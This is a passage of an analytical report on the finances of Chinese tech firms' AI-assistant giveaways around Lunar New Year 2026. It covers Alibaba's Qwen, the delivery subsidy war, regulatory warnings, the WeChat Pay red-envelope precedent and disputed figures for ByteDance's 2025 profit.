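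Alibaba's results look like the critics' best evidence. The company went from an operating profit of 28.5 billion yuan in the first quarter of 2025 to a small operating loss a year later, and it cited Qwen as one of the reasons. Profit for shareholders doubled over the same period, but only because Alibaba's investments in other companies had risen in value and losses on the sale of two retail chains had lowered profit the year before.

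Alibaba was also fighting a much more expensive subsidy war against Meituan and JD.com. At the end of April 2025 it launched Taobao Instant Commerce, which delivers meals, groceries and other goods within about an hour. It announced a plan to spend 50 billion yuan on subsidies, according to Caixin Global's *Chinese Regulators Demand Tech Giants End ‘Instant Retail’ Subsidy War* (2025). That is nearly 17 times the announced budget for Qwen's holiday campaign.

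The steepest part of Alibaba's profit decline came before the company relaunched Qwen in November 2025, so the app's promotion cannot explain it. Alibaba's preferred measure of profit is adjusted EBITA, which is roughly operating profit before share-based pay and write-downs of intangible assets. It fell by 14% in the second quarter of 2025 and by 78%, to 9.1 billion yuan, in the third. Alibaba (2025) put its new rapid delivery service first among the causes of both declines.

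Alibaba reports delivery under its Chinese e-commerce division and Qwen under a group of businesses called "All others". The table shows how much each division's adjusted EBITA changed from the same quarter a year before, in billions of yuan.

| Division | Oct–Dec 2025 | Jan–Mar 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese e-commerce, including rapid delivery | −25.8 | −15.7 |
| All others, including Qwen | −6.6 | −17.7 |
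| Rest of the company | +0.9 | +6.0 |
| Whole company | −31.5 | −27.5 |

In the last quarter of 2025, e-commerce accounted for about four fifths of the fall. In the quarter of the giveaways, the results of the division containing Qwen worsened more than those of e-commerce. Alibaba attributed this to investment in technology, including the cost of winning users for Qwen. It also cited that cost, along with delivery and cloud infrastructure, as a reason for its net cash outflow of 17.3 billion yuan that quarter. This is the clearest link any of the three companies has drawn between promoting an AI app and weaker finances.

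The giveaway still explains only a small part of the decline. Even if Alibaba charged all 5 billion yuan that Morgan Stanley estimated for vouchers to "All others", that would account for less than a third of the division's decline and less than a fifth of the company's. AI development probably explains much of the rest. VectorShift's (2026) summary of Alibaba's earnings call lists investment in foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products such as Qwen, ahead of the app itself.

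Alibaba's marketing spending was 18.5 billion yuan lower in the quarter of the giveaways than in the quarter before. The earlier quarter included the Singles' Day shopping festival in November, which is always expensive. An accounting change also makes the drop look larger than it was. Alibaba began deducting some merchant subsidies from revenue instead of recording them as marketing, which appears to have moved about 5 billion yuan out of marketing spending, judging by its growth figures.

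After the holiday, AI replaced delivery as the main pressure on profit. Adjusted EBITA in the second quarter of 2026 was 30% lower than a year before, and this time Alibaba (2026) named only investment in technology as the cause. In the third quarter, adjusted EBITA rose 260% to 32.6 billion yuan as the delivery service and the cloud business improved, according to AlphaSense's *Alibaba Group Holding Ltd Earnings*. A large rebound was likely because the year-earlier quarter covered the worst months of the delivery war.

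The delivery war is a better example of the payoff table than the AI giveaways are, because several companies subsidised similar purchases for months. Even there, the offers did not simply cancel out. Alibaba gained business, but at great expense. Its delivery revenue in the first quarter of 2026 was 7.3 billion yuan higher than a year earlier, but profit in the division that runs the service fell by 15.7 billion yuan.

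### Whether giveaways push prices down

Some analysts think the contest harms the whole economy. Jones, writing for Semafor, notes that companies have fought similar giveaway wars in industries from food delivery to fast fashion, which have added to deflation, a general fall in prices. Commentaries in Chinese state media have begun to warn of a damaging cycle. As the think tank Asia Society summarises them, falling prices reduce profits, lower profits hold down incomes and investment, and people then spend less, so prices fall again.

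The AI giveaways can only have contributed slightly to this. The assistants were already free, so the campaigns could not make them cheaper. Alibaba's vouchers reduced what people paid for tea and groceries, but only for a few weeks. Cash red envelopes do not lower prices, and people who spend the money add slightly to demand. Morgan Stanley put the total for all four campaigns at 8 billion yuan, which is less than six yuan for each person in China.

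The argument is stronger when it concerns the habit of competing through subsidies across many industries, but even then subsidies are only one of several causes. Asia Society also cites excess factory capacity, the fall in the property market and people's low expectations for their incomes. It attributes price wars to the wider system, including local officials' incentives and how state banks lend, and doubts that the government can end them without deeper reforms.

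### The regulator's meeting in February 2026

China's national market regulator, the State Administration for Market Regulation, had already intervened in the delivery war in July 2025. It summoned Meituan, JD.com and Ele.me, the Alibaba company whose network carried Alibaba's rapid deliveries, and told them to compete rationally.

The regulator next intervened in a subsidy contest during the AI giveaways, when it met seven platform businesses on Friday 13 February 2026. It announced the meeting on the 14th, which some accounts give as the date of the meeting. *Market regulator asks internet giants to avoid aggressive promotions, cutthroat competition* (Cheng, 2026) lists the businesses as Alibaba, ByteDance's Douyin, Baidu, Tencent, JD.com, Meituan and Taobao Flash Sale, another name for Alibaba's rapid-delivery service. The regulator told them to improve their internal compliance and follow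 four laws, on unfair competition, prices, consumer rights and e-commerce. It also told them to keep their promotions in order and end "involutionary" competition, according to Wallstreetcn's *The State Administration for Market Regulation interviewed platform companies such as Alibaba* (2026).

Cheng and Wallstreetcn both describe a warning about promotions in general, without mentioning AI. Others made the connection to AI themselves. CMS's *China regulatory update* describes the meeting as being about AI "red envelope" promotions, and Caixin Global linked the warning to the AI campaigns.

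The link is plausible because the meeting took place at the height of the giveaways and included all four companies running the largest ones. But the other three businesses at the meeting had competed in the delivery war, so the regulator probably had both contests in mind.

On the same day, the authorities issued new antitrust compliance guidelines for internet platforms. Bao (2026) reports in *Beijing Pressures Internet Platforms to Rein in Cutthroat Competition* that the guidelines cover exclusive deals and sales below cost. The part on sales below cost is the most relevant to free assistants and full-price vouchers.

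The warning did not stop the campaigns, and Alibaba opened its second round of vouchers the next day. The regulator can impose penalties. In a December 2025 case described by CMS, the regulator took 26.7 million yuan from a platform for offences that included charging merchants unreasonable fees and helping to spread misleading promotions. It does not appear to have imposed a comparable penalty for the AI giveaways.

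Later official action focused on shopping and travel. In March 2026 three Beijing city agencies summoned 12 platforms over practices such as forcing merchants into promotions. Taobao Instant Commerce had added merchants to promotions and changed their prices without permission, according to Caixin Global's *Beijing Summons Tech Giants to Curb Cutthroat Competition* (2026). In June the city's market regulator called in Alibaba, JD.com, Douyin and others about their marketing for a shopping festival, according to Jiang's *As 618 shopping frenzy grows, Beijing warns e-commerce giants over price-war tactics*. The reported complaints did not concern AI assistants.

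### Who gains from a subsidy

The simplest reply to the critics is that most of what the companies lose goes to other people. In the two-company example, the companies lose 4 billion yuan, which their users receive in cash or free tea. Society loses only what the contest wastes, such as advertising that cancels out, computing for requests that people make just to win a prize, and time spent passing on links. On this view, involution is mainly a problem for shareholders, unless the companies also make merchants pay for the discounts.

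Another reply is that a holiday offer lasting a few weeks is unlikely to make a large rival give up. Selling below cost is most harmful when a rich company can keep doing it until its competitors give up, and then raise its prices. Alibaba held 521 billion yuan in cash and other liquid investments at the end of March 2026, about a hundred times the highest estimate of what its vouchers cost. Tencent and ByteDance could also afford to continue their subsidies.

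The free assistants are harder to defend on these grounds, because they cost money to run all year. A start-up with no shop, game or video business has to find that money elsewhere. If the large companies outlast such rivals and then begin to charge, consumers could lose more than they gained from the vouchers. But DeepSeek's rise in early 2025 suggests that a small company with a good enough model can still break into the market.

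## The case for winning users first and earning from them later

The companies' main answer to the critics is that a free assistant doesn't have to pay for itself. Someone who wants a meal, a train ticket or a pair of shoes now opens a particular shop or platform's app. If they instead tell an assistant what they want, the assistant determines which sellers they see. The assistant's owner could then send the order to its own businesses or charge other companies for bringing them customers.

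Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a US think tank, told Michigan Public that Alibaba sees the AI model as "the starting point" for everything else people do online. Companies without a popular assistant worry about the same idea. Sang Jitao, a professor at Beijing Jiaotong University, told CGTN (2026) that an AI agent (a program that carries out tasks as well as answering questions) could become "the new gatekeeper of user access" if it controlled a phone's operating system.

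Companies also had a reason to spend early, because if they waited, they would have to win many future users from rivals' apps. By June 2025, 515 million people in China used generative AI, 266 million more than six months before, according to official figures in Inside Retail (2026). That was still only 36.5% of the population, so most people had yet to choose an assistant.

### What the executives said

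Alibaba's managers have made the argument most fully. A week after the Qwen app launched in November 2025, the chief executive, Eddie Wu, told investors that the app would gradually add shopping, maps and local services and become "the AI entry point for daily life", according to Wallstreetcn's *Alibaba conference call* (2025). Wu said no other Chinese company had both a leading model and such a wide range of consumer services. The following March, the chief financial officer, Toby Xu, said these services could "monetize through AI", according to VectorShift's transcript of that month's call.

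Wu also wanted users because they help improve the models. Their requests show developers where a model fails, and a better model should attract more users. Wu called this the "data flywheel effect", but in the same answer ranked improving the models above everything else.

ByteDance's chief executive, Liang Rubo, emphasised urgency when he told staff in January 2026 that a major opportunity comes along every 15 to 20 years. He cited Microsoft, Google and Apple as companies that had seized one, according to *ByteDance CEO Says the Company's Primary Focus is Doubao/Dola AI* (Sun, 2026). Dola is the international version of Doubao. Sun reports that Liang considered AI at least as important as the personal computer and the internet, while *ByteDance’s Annual Profit Tumbles Over 70% on TikTok Owner's AI Investment* (Lv, 2026) reports that he called it a larger opportunity than either.

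Liang also argued that companies have less and less time to seize these opportunities. The contest over personal computers lasted more than a decade, but the iPhone and Android had clearly won the smartphone contest by 2011, four years after Apple launched the iPhone. If the contest over AI assistants, which began with ChatGPT in November 2022, also took four years, it would be settled by late 2026. Lunar New Year 2026 would then be one of the last good chances to catch up, although two examples are weak evidence for a timetable.

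Liang was more patient about the technology. In August 2026 he told staff that ByteDance would accept a weaker position in the model race for a while to build a stronger technical foundation, according to Caixin's *ByteDance Accepts AI Gap, Sticks With In-House Models* (2026).

Pony Ma told Tencent employees in January 2026 that AI was the company's "only significant investment", according to *Yuanbao AI Spring Festival 1 billion red envelopes!* (Wallstreetcn, 2026). *Tencent's Ma Praises Alibaba's Qwen Integration, Pulls Up ByteDance's Doubao Phone* (Zheng, 2026) reports that Ma called Alibaba's integration of Qwen with its other services "commendable" but doubted that everyone would want an all-in-one product. WeChat would have no single central place for AI, and users would decide when and where to turn AI on.

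Allen Zhang, who led the team that created WeChat, said that with so many people already using WeChat, it is never too late to invest in AI. That is hard to reconcile with Liang's view that the window is shrinking. Tencent may be calmer because people already use WeChat to message, pay and shop, so it has less need for a new app to reach them.

### One purchase through Qwen

When a customer buys a cinema ticket through Qwen, for example, Alibaba or its affiliates could earn money at each step. The customer types "I want to watch a movie nearby", and Qwen recommends cinemas. Alibaba's ticketing service, Taopiaopiao, makes the booking and Alipay takes the payment, without the customer leaving the chat.

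| Step | Business involved | Possible income |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen recommends films and cinemas | Qwen | Cinemas or film distributors pay to appear first |
| The customer books a seat | Taopiaopiao | A fee on the ticket |
| The customer pays | Alipay | A payment fee, though Alibaba owns only part of Alipay's parent, Ant Group |
| The customer orders a meal or a ride afterwards | Alibaba's delivery and map services | A commission from the restaurant or ride company |

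Digiday's *Alibaba targets $100B in AI and cloud revenue over 5 years* describes this network of services as an advantage over OpenAI and Google, which don't own a comparable one. Charging sellers for a prominent position could be lucrative, since Alibaba already makes much of its money from merchants who advertise on its shopping sites. But an assistant usually offers a few suggestions instead of a long page of results, and people may stop trusting it if they think sellers paid for those suggestions.

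A purchase through Qwen also isn't necessarily a new sale for Alibaba. Someone who would otherwise have booked a cinema ticket through Taopiaopiao has only moved from one Alibaba app to another. Alibaba gains a sale if the customer would otherwise have used a rival such as Meituan or not gone to the cinema.

If Alibaba earned 3 yuan from each purchase before computing costs, it would recover a 25-yuan voucher after nine purchases, provided all of them were new business. If only one in three was new, it would need 25 purchases. By August 2026, 250 million people had made a first AI-driven purchase through Qwen, according to Statementdog's *阿里巴巴 (BABA) 2027 Q1 法說會逐字稿* (2026), a transcript of Alibaba's earnings call. Neither that total nor the number of holiday orders shows how much of the business was new.

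### How WeChat Pay won its users

Supporters of the giveaways can point to the success of WeChat Pay, which Tencent launched in August 2013, when Alibaba's Alipay was already well established. Tencent added digital red envelopes the following January. People could put money into an envelope and send it to a friend, or post it in a group chat and let the app divide it among those who opened it. *The red envelope war*, from the Swiss business school IMD, says this added an element of fun to money transfers.

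The envelopes also gave people a reason to set up the payment service, because they had to link a bank card to send one or to withdraw money they had received. Over seven days at Lunar New Year 2014, more than 8 million people opened WeChat Pay and linked a card, and users claimed about 40 million envelopes, according to Pekingnology. Alipay responded the same week by handing out 200 million yuan.

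Tencent's campaign cost it little because people were mostly sending each other their own money. Each sender also advertised the service to friends and relatives, who then had a reason to link a card. In 2026, Tencent itself supplied the billion yuan that Yuanbao gave away.

Tencent reached a much larger audience in 2015 by becoming the red-envelope partner of the Spring Festival Gala. IMD's *The red envelope war in 2018* reports that the five-hour broadcast had more than 700 million viewers. At set moments during the show, viewers shook their phones to win cash. The venture capital firm a16z says there were 500 million envelopes and that Tencent paid just $8 million for the sponsorship. More than 200 million users linked their payment details. People also sent each other over a billion envelopes that holiday, up from 40 million the year before.

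The sponsorship cost about four US cents for each of the 200 million people. This understates the campaign's full cost because it leaves out the cash in the envelopes, but a16z describes the envelopes as sponsored, which suggests that advertisers paid for much of that cash. The 200 million may also include people who had linked a card before the show. Even if Tencent paid several times as much per person, the campaign was a bargain.

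Tencent earned from those users later. Once people had linked a card to WeChat, they could pay with it in shops and for services inside the app, and Tencent could charge merchants for handling the payments. Payments and business services now bring Tencent more than 60 billion yuan a quarter. Alipay survived too, and George Chen, an analyst at the consultancy Asia Group, told Michigan Public that its competition with WeChat helped China's online shopping industry grow quickly.

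Tencent was open about wanting to repeat this success. It began testing Yuanbao's group chats on 26 January 2026, exactly 12 years after red envelopes first appeared in WeChat, according to EyeShenzhen (2026).

Many other companies have tried the same thing. Baidu gave away $134 million at the 2019 Gala, and in 2020 the short-video company Kuaishou and Alibaba's shopping site Taobao planned to give away $146 million each. Douyin pledged $290 million in sponsored prizes that year. a16z lists all of these campaigns but uses only WeChat Pay to show that a holiday promotion can change an app's future. Because WeChat Pay is a known success, judging the 2026 giveaways by that example alone would overstate their chances.

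### Why a payment app keeps people more easily

Linking a bank card takes some effort, and people seldom want to do it again, so the easiest way to pay is usually the app that already has their card. A new AI assistant, however, takes about a minute to install and works immediately, so someone can claim a free tea through Qwen and then use Doubao for their next question.

Payment apps also become more useful as more people join. If two people in a group of ten friends have WeChat Pay, only one pair can send each other money. If all ten have it, 45 pairs can, and shops have more reason to accept it. An AI assistant, by contrast, can answer a question just as well if none of the user's friends have it.

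Tencent is trying to give Yuanbao some of this advantage through group chats. *Tencent to Roll out New AI-driven Social Feature for Its Yuanbao App* (Sun, 2026) reports that Ma told staff Tencent wanted to start from its strengths in communication and its users' existing relationships. If a family plans its holidays in a Yuanbao group, a member who prefers Doubao still has a reason to keep Yuanbao. But the family probably already has a WeChat group, so Tencent has to persuade everyone to move or use both.

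The costs differ even more. A payment takes very little computing, and the merchant usually pays a fee for it. An assistant's costs grow with use. More complicated tasks raise them further, as 饶 (2026) points out in *云业务利润倍增、千问百亿投入，阿里Q3资本开支504.77亿*. Booking a cinema ticket can take several steps, so the purchases Alibaba most wants may also be among the most expensive requests to handle.

Alibaba's recent results illustrate the problem. In mid-2026 it began reporting Qwen together with its model laboratories and office assistant. That division lost 13.9 billion yuan in the second quarter, less than in the first because Alibaba spent less on marketing Qwen. The loss narrowed to 10.5 billion yuan in the third quarter but was still about three times as large as a year earlier. Alibaba attributed the year-on-year increase to AI investment and the rising cost of inference for the Qwen app. Alibaba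 could cut marketing after the holiday, but it has to keep paying for inference as long as people use the app.

### Memory, linked accounts and cheaper computing

Assistants could become harder to leave as they learn about their users. One that remembers a person's allergies, children's ages and unfinished projects saves them from explaining these again. This memory could help keep users, as a linked bank card does, but it takes time to build up, and someone who has used an app only to claim a voucher has little to lose by leaving. People can also copy the important facts into another assistant, which is much easier than moving a bank account.

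Links to shopping and payment accounts, such as the Alipay link Qwen used for the holiday tea orders, are probably stronger. Tencent has connected Yuanbao to WeChat's payment service, and Douyin users can message Doubao as they would a person. These links let the companies reuse ties their older apps built years ago.

However, the customer's main tie is still to Alipay, not Qwen. That tie keeps people using Qwen only if other assistants can't offer the same service. Alibaba can make it harder for rivals to offer it by refusing to connect its shops to their assistants, just as WeChat blocked links to competitors' promotions.

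ByteDance has tried to get around such barriers by building Doubao into phones' operating systems, where it can help people operate the phone. An assistant that can press the buttons in any app doesn't need the app owner's cooperation to place an order, so owning the shops would matter less. Ma called recording users' screens for this purpose "extremely unsafe and irresponsible". The privacy concern is reasonable, but Tencent also has a commercial interest in stopping a rival's assistant from operating WeChat.

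Alibaba expects to reduce the cost of answering users through better models and its own chips. Wu said in March 2026 that the design of the new Qwen3.5-Plus model made inference considerably more efficient. Alibaba's chip subsidiary, T-Head, had shipped 470,000 AI chips by February. Wu acknowledged that the chips were behind foreign ones in some respects, but expected Alibaba to get better value by designing its chips, models and data centres to work together.

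Total computing costs can rise even as each answer gets cheaper. If the cost per token halves while usage triples, the total rises by 50%. ByteDance's daily token use more than doubled between March and September 2025. Chip components have also become more expensive, and in November 2026 Wu said that changing government policies on computing might force Alibaba to scale back its long-term plans to expand capacity.

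The shortage of computing power also makes a free app more expensive, because Alibaba can't rent servers to cloud customers while they are answering free questions. Alibaba told investors that its AI servers typically earn back their cost within three years. The lost income is greatest when demand for computing is strongest, and Wu expects computing power to remain very scarce for three to five years, especially in China.

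### Joining to avoid being shut out

A company might still run a giveaway that it expected to lose money on if its assistant helped protect the profit it already makes. If most people began their shopping in Doubao, Alibaba might have to pay ByteDance for customers who now come to Taobao directly. Baidu could lose the searches that its advertising depends on.

Suppose a company expects a campaign costing 5 billion yuan to bring in only 2 billion. It also sees a 10% chance that a rival's assistant will take over online shopping and eventually cost it 80 billion yuan in profit. If the campaign cuts that chance to 5%, it avoids an expected loss of 4 billion yuan. The total benefit is then 6 billion, and the campaign is worthwhile. If the campaign instead cuts the chance from 5% to 2.5%, the total benefit is 4 billion yuan, which is less than the campaign costs.

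Nobody can measure these chances well, so executives could use the same reasoning to defend almost any budget. The protection also depends on whether people keep using the assistant. In *Yuanbao Party Falls Short of Meeting Tencent's Great AI Expectations*, Ma Jinnan (2026) warned that Tencent's billion yuan might attract only people who "grab the red envelopes and leave".

Tencent's position in January 2026 fits the defensive explanation. Ma admitted the company had been slow in AI, and the newly launched Qwen app was quickly catching up with Yuanbao, according to Sun (2026).

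But a company can miss one of Liang's great opportunities and still do well. Microsoft dominated personal computers and then failed in smartphones. It remained one of the world's most valuable companies because businesses kept buying its software and cloud services.

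## How far ByteDance's profit fell in 2025

Whether ByteDance can afford to wait for its AI users to pay depends partly on how much the rest of the company earns. Published figures for its 2025 net profit range from about $9 billion to about $50 billion. The outlets probably used different definitions of profit, and under at least one of them ByteDance's profit rose.

### What the outlets reported

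ByteDance publishes no group accounts, and a chart of its corporate structure apparently did not become public until March 2023, according to Fortune (2023). Some subsidiaries must file accounts, however. 凤凰网's *TikTok欧洲和拉美营收91亿美元，首次盈利* (2026) reports that the British company that runs TikTok in the UK, Europe and Latin America had revenue of $9.1 billion in 2025 and made its first profit. Its revenue was less than 5% of the group's.

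The group-wide figures come from unnamed people who have seen them. Bloomberg's *TikTok Owner ByteDance on Track for $50 Billion Profit in 2025* (19 December 2025) put net income for the first three quarters at about $40 billion. ByteDance had already beaten its internal target and was heading for roughly $50 billion for the year.

Chinese media then reported on 20 April 2026 that profit had fallen by more than 70%. Caixin's *ByteDance's Profit Plunges 70% on Aggressive AI Spending* (2026) says the company "disclosed" operating data that day. But Lv, writing for Yicai, says ByteDance had not confirmed the figures, and Yang, in *ByteDance profit drops over 70% as AI spending surges*, attributes them to a person familiar with the matter. All three articles give the same growth rates for revenue in China and abroad and blame AI spending for the fall in profit. They may well share a source, so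 they only weakly confirm one another.

Li Liang, a vice-president of Douyin Group, ByteDance's Chinese business, replied in a post the same day. Li did not dispute the 70% figure but said it followed International Financial Reporting Standards (IFRS), under which net profit includes some non-cash gains and losses. According to The Standard, the figure therefore reflected changes in preferred-share and option costs as well as rising investment in new businesses. Li said that profit excluding the preferred-share and option costs had grown. Neither The Standard nor Caixin reports Li giving an amount.

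Caixin's *Tech Brief (April 21)* (2026) reports a stronger statement from Li, that the fall came "mainly" from those costs. The Standard's account leaves open the possibility that investment caused much of the fall.

Later reports did not repeat the claim that profit fell. In May 2026, Bloomberg's *ByteDance Weighs Capex of as Much as $70 Billion in AI Push* (2026) again put 2025 profit at roughly $50 billion. In September, The Information put it at $42 billion, up 27% from 2024, citing three people with knowledge of the finances, according to 凤凰网's *因AI投入加大，消息称字节跳动今年上半年利润降至200亿美元* (2026).

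| Date | Who reported it | Profit for 2025 | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 December 2025 | Bloomberg | Heading for roughly $50 billion | "Net income" |
| 20 April 2026 | Caixin, Lv and Yang | Down more than 70% | "Net profit", on IFRS according to Li |
| 20 April 2026 | Li Liang | Up, no amount given | Profit without preferred-share and option costs |
| 27 May 2026 | Bloomberg | Roughly $50 billion | "Profit" |
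| 15 September 2026 | The Information | $42 billion, up 27% | "Net profit" |

The outlets agree much more closely on revenue. If domestic revenue grew by 20% and overseas revenue by 50%, as the April reports said, total revenue would have risen from $155 billion in 2024 to about $198 billion in 2025. The Information reported about $200 billion, an increase of 29%.

The $186 billion figure that 凤凰网 repeats from Forbes is probably too low. It would mean the whole company grew by 20%, no faster than its Chinese business alone.

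The profit figures cannot all measure the same thing. If ByteDance earned $40 billion in the first nine months and $9 billion over the full year, it would have lost $31 billion in the last three months. That is more than half of its revenue for the quarter, and spending on chips and research could hardly have caused such a large loss so quickly.

### How a rising valuation becomes a loss

Investors in a start-up usually buy convertible preferred shares. Holders are paid before ordinary shareholders if the company closes, and they can exchange their shares for ordinary ones, normally when the company lists on a stock market. Many of these shares also let the holder demand the money back if the company has not listed by a certain date. IFRS treats shares with that right as debt because the company might have to repay the investor. The company usually has to record the debt at the shares' current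 value, which may be far more than investors paid.

Suppose a company's profit from running its business is $3 billion this year. Its accounts might develop as follows:

1. In January, investors pay $2 billion for preferred shares that represent 20% of the company, which is therefore worth $10 billion. The company receives the cash and records a debt of $2 billion.
2. The business does well, and by December the whole company is worth $50 billion. The investors' 20% is now worth $10 billion.
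3. The company raises the recorded debt from $2 billion to $10 billion and books the increase of $8 billion as a loss.
4. Ignoring tax, it reports a net loss of $5 billion, although it made $3 billion from its business and paid the investors nothing.

Pandaily's *ByteDance Did Not Lose $84.9B in 2021 as Claimed* includes an example in which the Chinese outlet LatePost used the same two valuations but calculated a loss of $40 billion. That figure would be correct only if preferred investors owned the whole company.

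If its value fell from $50 billion to $40 billion the next year, the company would instead reduce the debt by $2 billion and book a gain. When the company lists, the preferred shares normally turn into ordinary ones, the debt disappears and these losses stop. Meituan and Kuaishou both showed net losses of tens of billions of yuan in their listing documents for similar reasons, according to Pandaily.

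These losses matter to ordinary shareholders because part of the company's increased value belongs to the preferred investors. But the losses do not reduce the money available for computing or giveaways.

### ByteDance's accounts for 2021

In August 2022 ByteDance sent its staff a financial report, which The Wall Street Journal obtained. Most of the items in the table below come from the Journal's account, which Fox Business carried as *TikTok parent ByteDance sees losses swell in push for growth*. The two remainders are the differences between the reported totals and the other items.

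| 2021 | Billions of dollars |
|---|---|
| Revenue | 61.7 |
| Cost of sales | −27.4 |
| Research and development | −14.6 |
| Selling and marketing | −19.2 |
| Other operating costs (remainder) | about −7.7 |
| **Operating loss** | **−7.15** |
| Changes in the value of convertible securities | −75.6 |
| Tax and other items (remainder) | about −2.1 |
| **Net loss** | **−84.9** |

The change in the securities' value accounted for 89% of the net loss and exceeded the year's revenue. Pandaily reported that ByteDance still had about $34.1 billion in cash at the end of the year. Its operating loss was more than three times the 2020 loss, but less than a tenth of the net loss.

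These charges can change quickly. In the next quarter, the first of 2022, ByteDance made an operating profit but still reported a net loss of $4.7 billion, compared with $29.1 billion a year earlier. The improvement of $24.4 billion was larger than the quarter's revenue of $18.3 billion, so better operating results cannot account for it. The Journal suggested that ByteDance had adjusted its valuation after the Chinese government's crackdown on technology companies.

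Li's explanation for 2025 therefore has a precedent in ByteDance's accounts, where IFRS net profit had already been a poor guide to how the business was doing.

### Where the $9 billion estimate comes from

The lowest figure for 2025 comes from Yicai, which estimated that ByteDance had probably made about $9 billion. Yicai applied the fall of more than 70% to a 2024 net profit of $33 billion. The estimate is reliable only if the $33 billion and the 70% use the same measure of profit.

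The $33 billion figure for 2024 appears to belong to a series in which profit rose in 2025. Lv says ByteDance reported the figure, but it matches one that people briefed on the results gave Bloomberg for *TikTok Drives ByteDance's 29% Growth While China Business Slows* (2025). They called it simply "net profit". The Information's 2025 figure of $42 billion is 27% higher than the year before, which also implies a 2024 profit of $33 billion.

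Profit margins support this. The Information put ByteDance's net margin, or profit as a share of revenue, at 26% in 2023 and 21% in 2024, according to 凤凰网's *因加大AI投入，字节跳动2026上半年净利润下降* (2026). On this measure, the margin for the whole of 2025 was also about 21%, with a profit of $42 billion on revenue of $200 billion, compared with $33 billion on $155 billion in 2024.

No outlet has published ByteDance's IFRS profit for 2024. A fall of more than 70% would leave less than $6 billion if that profit was $20 billion, or less than $12 billion if it was $40 billion. Yicai's figure of $9 billion lies between these two limits, but this doesn't support it, because the 2024 profits used here are only assumptions.

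AI spending is also unlikely to explain a fall from $33 billion to $9 billion. If costs had grown at the same rate as revenue, profit would have reached about $43 billion, so ByteDance would have needed another $34 billion of costs in one year. Bloomberg's May report implies that its 2025 capital expenditure on AI and everything else was below $35 billion, and companies spread such spending over several years when calculating profit. Salaries and rented computing reduce profit immediately, but they would have had to rise enormously to make up the difference.

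Semafor's view of the fall as a sign of wider financial difficulty holds only if spending, and not accounting, caused most of it.

### Could preferred shares explain the 2025 figure?

ByteDance became more valuable during 2025, but how much more depends on which price one uses. In November 2024 it offered to buy back shares at a valuation of about $300 billion, according to Edwards's *TikTok parent ByteDance valued at about $300 billion, WSJ says* (2024). An offer to staff in early 2025 valued it at about $312 billion, or $189.90 a share, The Standard reported. Another offer that autumn raised the price to $200.41 a share and the valuation to more than $330 billion, according to Arab News' *TikTok owner ByteDance sets valuation at over $330 billion as revenue grows* (2025).

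In November 2025 the investment firm Capital Today paid about $300 million for a block of ByteDance shares at a valuation of $480 billion. Cao and Fan report in *ByteDance's valuation soars to US$480b in share auction* that as many as seven bidders took part and that the seller had started from a valuation of $360 billion.

The following calculation is an illustration, not an estimate of what happened. If ByteDance's profit before the disputed charges was $42 billion or $50 billion, and its IFRS profit was $9 billion, the charges must account for a gap of $33 billion or $41 billion. The $9 billion is Yicai's figure, used because no better number has been published. Dividing the gap by the increase in ByteDance's valuation gives the share of the company that preferred investors would need to own for their shares to account for the whole gap.

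| Change in valuation | Stake needed if profit was otherwise $42 billion | Stake needed if profit was otherwise $50 billion |
|---|---|---|
| $312 billion to $480 billion | 20% | 24% |
| $312 billion to $400 billion | 38% | 47% |
| $312 billion to $333 billion | Over 100% (impossible) | Over 100% (impossible) |

Li's explanation works easily in the top row. Changing the IFRS profit to $5 billion would only raise the 20% to 22%. Outside investors do hold shares of the right kind. A Fidelity fund's 2023 filing, reproduced on CapEdge, lists ByteDance "Series E1" shares as convertible preferred stock. But outsiders cannot check the size of the preferred investors' combined stake because, as The China Project's *TikTok is mostly owned by Americans* points out, ByteDance does not have to disclose its owners.

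The bottom row is a serious problem for Li's explanation. The $333 billion comes from The Information's *ByteDance to Buy Back Shares at $400 Billion Valuation*, which describes a 2026 offer to investors at 20% above the previous year's valuation. If ByteDance valued itself close to that buyback price in its accounts at the end of 2025, preferred shares alone could not have produced the gap. Starting from the November 2024 valuation of $300 billion doesn't help much, since preferred investors would still need to own the entire company to explain the smaller gap.

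The 70% fall is also hard to explain. ByteDance's 2024 accounts would have included a charge for preferred shares too, so the charge must have been much larger in 2025 to reduce profit that sharply. But the buyback valuation rose by about the same amount each year, from $268 billion to $300 billion and then to about $333 billion.

However, buyback prices may be too low, because ByteDance sets them and staff who want cash have few other buyers. The Fidelity fund valued its ByteDance shares at about $240 each in 2023, well above the $189.90 that ByteDance offered staff two years later. In September 2026 CapLight, which tracks trading in private companies' shares, valued ByteDance at $630 billion, 董 reports, but the company's offer to investors that autumn valued it at $400 billion.

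The auction price may be too high for the opposite reason. The block was less than 0.1% of the company, and one person told Cao and Fan that bidding was probably aggressive because investors can rarely buy that many existing shares. Comparing a staff buyback at the start of the year with an auction at the end also exaggerates the increase. SoftBank, Fidelity and T. Rowe Price had already valued ByteDance at more than $400 billion by early 2025.

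IFRS requires the price a willing buyer and seller would agree on at the end of the year, so ByteDance could reasonably have used a figure between the buyback and auction prices in its accounts. The middle row of the table is perhaps the most realistic, but it holds only if preferred investors own a large minority of the company.

The option costs that Li mentioned could explain part of the gap. IFRS requires a company to count the options it gives staff as an expense. If the company regularly buys their shares for cash, it may also have to record a larger debt to staff when the share price rises. ByteDance buys back staff shares twice a year with its own money, and it raised the price it pays by about 11% between late 2024 and autumn 2025.

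But options are part of what ByteDance pays its staff. Without them it would presumably have to offer higher salaries, so a profit figure that leaves out their cost makes the company look more profitable than it is. Lv's source also listed pressure to retain talent among the reasons for the fall in profit. Some of the option costs may therefore be AI spending, which would make Li's distinction between the two less clear.

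Investors' interest in ByteDance's AI may also have reduced its reported profit by increasing the preferred-share charge. Cao and Fan say that buyers wanted the shares partly because of the company's rapidly developing AI, and the higher share price may have caused most of the fall in IFRS profit.

### What Li conceded

Li accepted that ByteDance's operating margin had fallen in the second half of 2025, though not as steeply as the media had reported. Operating profit leaves out changes in the value of preferred shares, so the decline was in the business itself. Li attributed it to slower growth in shopping on Douyin and more investment in new businesses, and only the second could include AI.

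Other reports allow a rough estimate of the decline. The Information put net profit for the first half of 2026 at $20 billion, down by a single-digit percentage from a year earlier, so profit for the first half of 2025 must have been between about $20 billion and $22 billion. That leaves a similar amount for the second half. Revenue was about $91 billion in the first half, according to quarterly figures in Arab News, and therefore about $109 billion in the second.

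On those numbers, the net margin fell from 22–24% to 18–20%, a decline of two to six percentage points. That is roughly $2 billion to $6 billion less profit over the half-year. "Slightly", the word Caixin used in reporting Li's reply, is fair for a drop of $2 billion but mild for one of $6 billion. Even $6 billion is far less than the $24 billion drop in Yicai's estimate.

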